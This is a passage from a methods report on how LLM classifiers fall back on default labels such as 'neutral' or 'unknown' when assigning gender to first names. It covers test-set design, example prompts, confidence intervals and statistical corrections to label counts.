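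But instructions can't explain why models differ under the same prompt. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 received identical definitions of "neutral" and applied them in opposite ways. Pramanik and colleagues blame their instructions because the four chatbots behaved alike. However, the chatbots probably also share much of their training text and had similar post-training, which could produce the same resemblance.

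### Reference labels that readers would dispute

The error may be in the answer key rather than in the model's answers. The 2024 test counted a name as neutral if each sex made up at least 10% of the babies given that name, so a model that took "predominantly" in the prompt literally would fail to label many of these names neutral.

The number of reference-neutral names that a reader also labels neutral depends on what the reader takes "predominantly" to mean. Suppose these names are spread evenly between 10% and 90% girls, and the reader calls a name predominantly male or female once one sex reaches a share c. The reader then labels a fraction (2c − 1)/0.8 of the names neutral. A reader who sets c at 75% would have a neutral recall of 62.5%, and one who sets it at two thirds would have 41.7%, even if both know the gender split of every name.

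For the cut-off alone to explain GPT-3.5's neutral recall of 16%, it would have to be at about 56%. Few people would call a name predominantly female when 56 girls and 44 boys have it, so the disputed cut-off probably explains some of GPT-3.5's misses but not all. This estimate assumes an even spread of names, which is a guess. If most of the neutral names were close to the 10% limit, the cut-off could explain much more.

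Disputed labels can't explain why Llama 2 answered "neutral" even for names given almost entirely to boys. They also can't explain a strong lean towards one gender, unless most of the neutral names on the list lean that way too.

### Which explanations researchers have tested

Models seldom answer "neutral" for neutral names, most plausibly because of their training text. If one gender dominates their answers, the most plausible reason is a label preference. Neither explanation has been tested directly on names. Instructions are the cause with the best experimental support, but that evidence is mostly about how often a model withholds a label and less about which gender it picks.

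In the table, "tested" means researchers changed that factor alone, and "mixed" means they changed it along with something else. "Proposed" means the explanation fits but nobody has isolated it. A dash means the explanation doesn't apply, doesn't fit, or has no evidence for or against it.

| Case | Training text | Label preference | Post-training | Instructions | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
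| GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 give neutral names a gender | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Mixed | Proposed |
| Llama 2 answers "neutral" for nearly every name | – | Proposed | Proposed | Mixed | – |
| Haiku and Gemini answer "Unknown" for Chinese names | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Tested | – |
| Models choose "he" or "she" for a person of unstated gender | Proposed | Tested (order of options) | – | Tested | – |
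| Translations default to masculine forms | Proposed | – | Mixed | – | – |
| Models sort film reviews under arbitrary pairs of words | – | Tested | – | – | – |
| Models answer "Unknown" to logic questions | – | Tested (little effect from changing the word) | – | Tested (option added) | – |
| Chatbots overuse fallback labels on Bengali comments | – | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed |
| Models miss or over-flag hateful and offensive tweets | – | Proposed | Proposed | Mixed | – |

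## How to test a classifier for a default label

Three hundred names are enough to detect a strong default label. Labelling them once costs about ten cents at the rates Pipal and colleagues paid for two small commercial models. Most of the work is choosing names whose correct labels few people would dispute.

### Choosing the names

The names should come from birth records for the same country and birth years as the people on the real list. For authors now aged 30 to 70, those years are about 1956 to 1996.

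A tester should set the cut-off for "neutral" before running the classifier. Under a 10–90 rule, a name is neutral if girls make up 10% to 90% of the babies given it. A 40–60 rule works the same way with a narrower range. In 2022, girls made up 79.0% of American babies named Avery and 10.0% of those named Logan, according to BeenVerified's *Gender-Neutral Names Hit a Record High in 2022* (2023), a press release from a people-search company. Avery is neutral under the wide rule but not the narrow one, and Logan is at the lower limit of the wide rule.

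The narrow rule is better for finding a default. Hardly anyone would call an evenly split name "predominantly" male, so that answer is an error rather than a disagreement about definitions. The wide rule suits a study that will assign each person the majority gender of their name, because it flags every name for which that would be wrong at least 10% of the time. Names between the two rules can go into the test as separate "leaning" rows, which show how large a majority a name needs before the model labels it male or female.

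Each name in the test needs a minimum number of bearers, because small counts give unreliable estimates. If a name has ten recorded bearers, five of each sex, the true share of women could plausibly be from 24% to 76%. With 1,000 bearers split evenly, the range is 47% to 53%. A minimum of 1,000 also limits the error from the small counts that the Social Security Administration leaves out. Over 20 years, a name recorded for 1,000 boys and no girls could have at most four unrecorded girls a year, or 80 in all. They would make up 7.4% of the total, so the name would still count as male under either rule.

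Neutral names are often rarer than male and female ones, and a model may do worse on them just because they are rare. Testers can control for this by drawing half of the neutral names from the most common ones and half from the rarer ones, then pairing each with a male name and a female name that have about as many bearers. They should report results for the two halves separately, because the results can differ greatly. When Pipal and colleagues tested Genderize.io on Chinese names, it gave the majority gender for 70.4% of the names it labelled when they counted each name once, but 84.2% when they weighted names by number of bearers.

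The neutral names should also include as many majority-female names as majority-male ones. A model that always picks the majority gender will then label half of them female and half male, so a lean toward one gender can't come from the list.

Finally, draw twice as many names as the test needs and set half aside for choosing the prompt. A prompt chosen for doing well on 300 names will look better on those names than on new ones.

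### The prompt and the answer sheet

If a study has already settled on a prompt, that is the one to test. Otherwise, this one states the 40–60 rule and keeps "neutral" apart from "unknown":

> How do people in the United States use the first name Riley? Answer with one word. male: more than 60% of people with this name are male. female: more than 60% are female. neutral: neither is true. unknown: you do not recognise the name.

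The tester sends each name in a separate request at temperature zero and saves the full reply, the model version, and the date. The tester then sorts the replies into six columns: male, female, neutral, unknown, refusal, and unreadable. An unreadable reply contains none of the permitted labels or more than one.

The last two columns matter because researchers often fold such replies into a real label or drop them. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, had language models list the values a sentence appeals to and counted unreadable replies as "no value", the same as a genuine negative. They checked that this couldn't explain their main result, but the labels alone don't show which replies were unreadable. In the voter study, Haiku sometimes answered "Middle Eastern", which wasn't one of the four categories Pipal and colleagues scored. Counting those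 answers as White rather than as missing cut the error in the age gap from 6.0 to 5.4 years.

### What to read first

Print the whole table of counts before calculating any average. The invented model from the start of the report used only three of the six columns, and its neutral row was 8 male, 88 female and 4 neutral.

The first step is to check neutral recall. The next steps are to read across the neutral row, including the unknown, refusal and unreadable columns, and to calculate the one-gender share. None of these results depends on how many male and female names the test contains.

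The precision of each label and the bias ratios come next, because they do depend on that mix. Accuracy comes last.

| Pattern in the table | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Low neutral recall, high one-gender share | Default to one gender |
| Low neutral recall, one-gender share near 50% | The model avoids "neutral" but has no overall lean |
| High neutral recall, low male and female recall | Default to "neutral" |
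| Most names of every kind in the "unknown" column | Default to "unknown" |
| High recall in all three rows | No default label on these names |

The second pattern is easy to misread, because the one-gender share averages above 50% by chance alone. If a model's label for each of 96 names were as random as a coin flip, the share would average about 54%.

### How much could be chance

Each percentage needs an interval that shows how much it could change with a different sample of names. The textbook interval (the percentage plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) works badly on small tests, and it has zero width when a model gets every item right or every item wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that, with 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend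 the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

For k successes out of n, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In Python, `binomtest(4, 100).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` from SciPy's statistics module gives the same result.

| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral recall | 4 of 100 | 4.0% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
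| One-gender share (female) | 88 of 96 | 91.7% | 84% to 96% |
| Female precision | 97 of 191 | 50.8% | 44% to 58% |
| Neutral precision | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 22% to 78% |
| Neutral recall if the model never says "neutral" | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |

With 100 neutral names, the first two results are clear, since even the favourable ends of their intervals show a severe skew. The neutral precision is almost useless as an estimate because the model answered "neutral" only eight times. The one-gender share has the same problem when a model rarely picks a gender. If it labels only ten neutral names with a gender, nine of them "female", the interval for that share runs from 60% to 98%.

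Running the same 100 names ten times gives about 100 independent observations, because the repeated answers are nearly copies of each other. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent makes the confidence interval far too narrow.

### From the test to a real list

A balanced test gives the wrong precision for a real list. You can correct this by multiplying each row of error rates by the share of people on the real list who belong in that row, then recalculating precision down the columns.

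The share of people with neutral names depends heavily on how "neutral" is defined. BeenVerified put it at nearly 15% of US births in 2022, counting a name as neutral if boys and girls each made up at least 5% of the babies given it. Hello!'s *Gender neutral baby names are on the rise* (2025) cites *The Atlantic*'s figure of 6% for 2021. Here are the invented model's results at both shares, with everyone else split evenly between male and female names.

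| People with neutral names | Female precision | Neutral precision | Share of labels that are "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% (the balanced test) | 50.8% | 50.0% | 63.7% |
| 15% | 72.4% | 26.1% | 57.0% |
| 6% | 84.9% | 11.3% | 53.7% |

These two published shares only illustrate the arithmetic. The error rates and the population share must use the same cut-off. BeenVerified's 5% rule classes Dylan, which was 92.8% male in 2022, as neutral, so a model that labels Dylan male makes an error under that rule but not under the other two. The shares also count babies, so the error rates should be weighted by the number of bearers. It is safer to calculate the share directly from the birth records used to build the test.

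### Controls that separate the causes

The main test shows that a default exists but not where it comes from. Each control below changes one thing about the prompt and reruns the same names.

| Control | Sample wording | Result and what it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the labels | "Answer neutral, female or male." | If the default moves to whichever label now holds the old position, the model favours a position. |
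| Rename "neutral" | "Answer male, female or unisex." Then try "both". | If correct answers rise on neutral names but not false ones on gendered names, the word "neutral" was the obstacle. |
| Use letters | "A: male. B: female. C: neutral." Then rotate the letters. | If the default stays with a letter, the model favours that letter. If it stays with a meaning, the label word is not the cause. |
| Add or remove "unknown" | "If you do not recognise the name, answer unknown." | If "neutral" answers turn into "unknown", the model was using "neutral" for doubt. |
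| Ask for a percentage | "What percentage of people named Riley in the United States are women? Answer with a number." | If the numbers track the records but the labels do not, the model has the information and fails to connect it to "neutral". |
| Use invented names | "How would people use the first name Pelcra?" | If one gender dominates across varied invented names, the lean doesn't depend on knowledge of real names. |
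| Repeat at temperature one | The original prompt, 20 times per name | If a fixed answer breaks up into something like 11 to 9, a slight preference was producing it. |

Two causes need different checks. Comparing how often the model answers "neutral" in the middle band and in the leaning rows tests whether the reference labels are the cause. A model that answers "neutral" for most names near 50% but few near 20% or 80% is applying a narrower definition of "neutral" and doesn't have a default label. Running an open model's base and tuned versions on the same names in the same format tests whether later training is the cause. Changing the prompt's wording can't isolate this cause, and the base version of a closed model is usually unavailable.

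No control isolates the effect of the training text either. The percentage prompt comes closest, because if the training text is the cause, the model should give accurate percentages but few "neutral" labels. A model that answers 50% for every name, including Michael, would also look accurate on the neutral names, so the male and female names have to go through the same prompt.

Invented names still contain clues to gender. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), researchers asked two chatbots to continue sentences such as "Although Pelcra was sick". Women's names in English end in a vowel more often than men's names do, so the researchers compared Pelcra with Pelcrad. ChatGPT used a feminine pronoun 71% of the time for names ending in a vowel and 25% for names ending in a consonant. For Vicuna, an open model, the figures were 40% and 2%.

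An invented-name test should therefore use pairs like these, so that each ending appears equally often. Averaged over both endings, ChatGPT used feminine pronouns about 48% of the time and Vicuna about 21%. Both models responded to the sound of the name, but only Vicuna also clearly leaned away from "she". The study used only 16 sentence openings, and both models are from 2023.

Repeat runs at temperature zero check whether the service gives stable answers. When Pipal and colleagues classified 200 voters by race a second time, every voter that Haiku labelled in both runs got the same label, and 101 of the 103 labels missing from the first run were missing again. If several names change label between two prompts, noise from the service is therefore an unlikely cause, though the result could still depend on which names happened to be chosen.

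This can be judged by comparing how many names switched in each direction and ignoring the rest. Renaming "neutral" might move ten names into the category and two out of it. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With seven controls, one such result is not surprising, so it is worth repeating the test on the names set aside.

### Replacing or repairing the labels

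For names, the best remedy is often to replace the model with a lookup table. Anyone who has the birth records needed to build this test can also use them to look up most of the names they want to classify. A table gives the actual percentage of women for each name, and the user can apply any cut-off to it. *The Legibility Gap* used a table that combines 36 sources from more than 150 countries and includes a measure of uncertainty for each name.

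In Pipal and colleagues' results for 300 mostly Western political scientists, a language model was no more accurate than name tables. Genderize.io and an R package built on US birth records were each correct for 97.4% of the people they labelled. Haiku was correct for 97.0%, but it labelled 45 people that Genderize.io could not. On the Chinese names, the R package labelled only 3.8%, and 56.5% of those labels were correct. It therefore makes sense to use a table for the country in question first, and the model only for names the table lacks. The model's default will still affect those names, so a study should report its results with and without them.

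If the model has to do the labelling, researchers can next try asking it for the percentage of women with each name and applying the cut-off in a spreadsheet. This avoids the word "neutral" and means the model doesn't have to follow a threshold, which small models did badly in the abstention tests described earlier. But this method is untested on neutral names. You and colleagues and Pipal and colleagues both asked only for categories. The models could give round numbers like 50 and 95 that carry little more information than a label.

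The choice of threshold would matter too. Yeste and Rosso studied classifiers that detect values such as security or achievement in sentences from news articles and party manifestos. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifiers found 39% too few mentions of values, and at the threshold with the best macro-F1 they found 28% too many. When Yeste and Rosso set each threshold so that the classifier used a label as often as human annotators did, the total was within 1% of the annotators' total, with the same macro-F1. For names, the equivalent is to choose the threshold at which the model labels as many names neutral as are neutral in the birth records, using a sample with the same mix of names as the real list.

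Among the prompt changes, adding labelled examples has the most evidence, but that evidence is mixed. In the 2024 test, examples raised neutral recall for three models on every set of names but halved it for Mixtral on the US names. With five examples in a prompt about race, Haiku's coverage of 200 voters rose from 50% to 82%, while its accuracy on the voters it labelled fell from 80% to 59%. It labelled more of the 200 voters correctly (about 48%, up from 40%), but also many more incorrectly. Examples that give each name a single label, with the three labels equally common, would be a fairer test than the contradictory pairs in the 2024 prompt, but nobody seems to have tried them.

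Calibration with an empty input or a batch average is untested on neutral names, and it can produce too many "neutral" answers when few of the names are neutral.

Fine-tuning produced the highest accuracy in the 2024 test, but its advantage varied. BERT beat the best prompted model by 16 points on the US names, 20 points on the French names and only three points on the Alberta names. The amount of training data doesn't explain the differences, because BERT had a larger advantage on the French names with 8,625 training entries than on the US names with 78,480. Anyone with enough labelled names to fine-tune a model also has a name table, so fine-tuning makes sense mainly for names outside the table. A fair test would therefore use only names absent from the training data.

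### Correcting the counts

A study that needs only totals can leave the labels alone and correct the count, using the error rates from the test. For two labels, the formula is the one given earlier for hateful tweets. Researchers call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and it works well when the classifier is good. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether items from different peer reviews were similar. It found 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others, so the corrected share is

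(observed share − 0.032) / 0.840

Dividing by 0.840 enlarges any error in the observed share by only about a fifth, but the correction can still be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of UK police logs, the correction lowered the estimated share of incidents with signs of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%, with an interval of 2.1% to 4.0%.

For a label that the model almost never uses, the correction fails. The invented model answers "neutral" for 4% of neutral names and 2% of all others. On a list of 1,000 names with N neutral ones, the expected number of "neutral" answers is 20 + 0.02N, so

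estimated N = (number of "neutral" answers − 20) / 0.02

If the model gives 21 "neutral" answers, the estimate is 50 neutral names. With 22 answers it is 100, and with 19 it is −50. The number of "neutral" answers would vary by four or five by chance alone, which moves the estimate by more than 200 names. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines an automated judge that missed most defects, also concludes that near-zero rates carry no information about the true share.

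Error rates from a small test are also uncertain. If a model labels all 100 female names correctly, its true recall could be as low as 96.3%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes a correction that includes this uncertainty in the final interval, even when the test contains no errors of one kind. The test items also have to resemble the real list. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends drawing them with the same sampling method as the data and applying the same weights.

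Comparisons between groups are harder, because the model may make different errors in each. Yeste and Rosso corrected their counts for manifestos and news using the same error rates for both, and the differences between the two came out 2.6 to 3.9 times too large. Their classifier gave false labels more often in manifestos. Among sentences that did not express "Universalism: concern", it wrongly gave that label to 8.1% in manifestos and 2.8% in news. Someone who measures error rates on American names and applies them to both American and Chinese authors could make the same mistake.

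Checking a sample from each group separately did better. Prediction-powered inference corrects the model's figure for a group by its average error on a checked sample from that group. Suppose a model labels 48% of the authors in one field as women. In a random sample of 100 of them, it labels 45 as women, but only 39 say they are. The model overstates the share by six points, so the corrected figure is 42%. This method found 86% of the clear differences between languages in Yeste and Rosso's data, compared with 49% for their best simple counts.

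The checked sample must be reasonably large. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, sets a minimum of 15 human labels and advises against using the model if its scores barely correlate with human ones. Yeste and Rosso suggest about 20 documents per group, but their documents averaged 28 sentences each, so 20 documents supplied well over 500 labelled sentences, while 20 names would supply only 20 labels. The sample must also include people the model left unlabelled, since dropping them would bring back the selection problem from the voter study.
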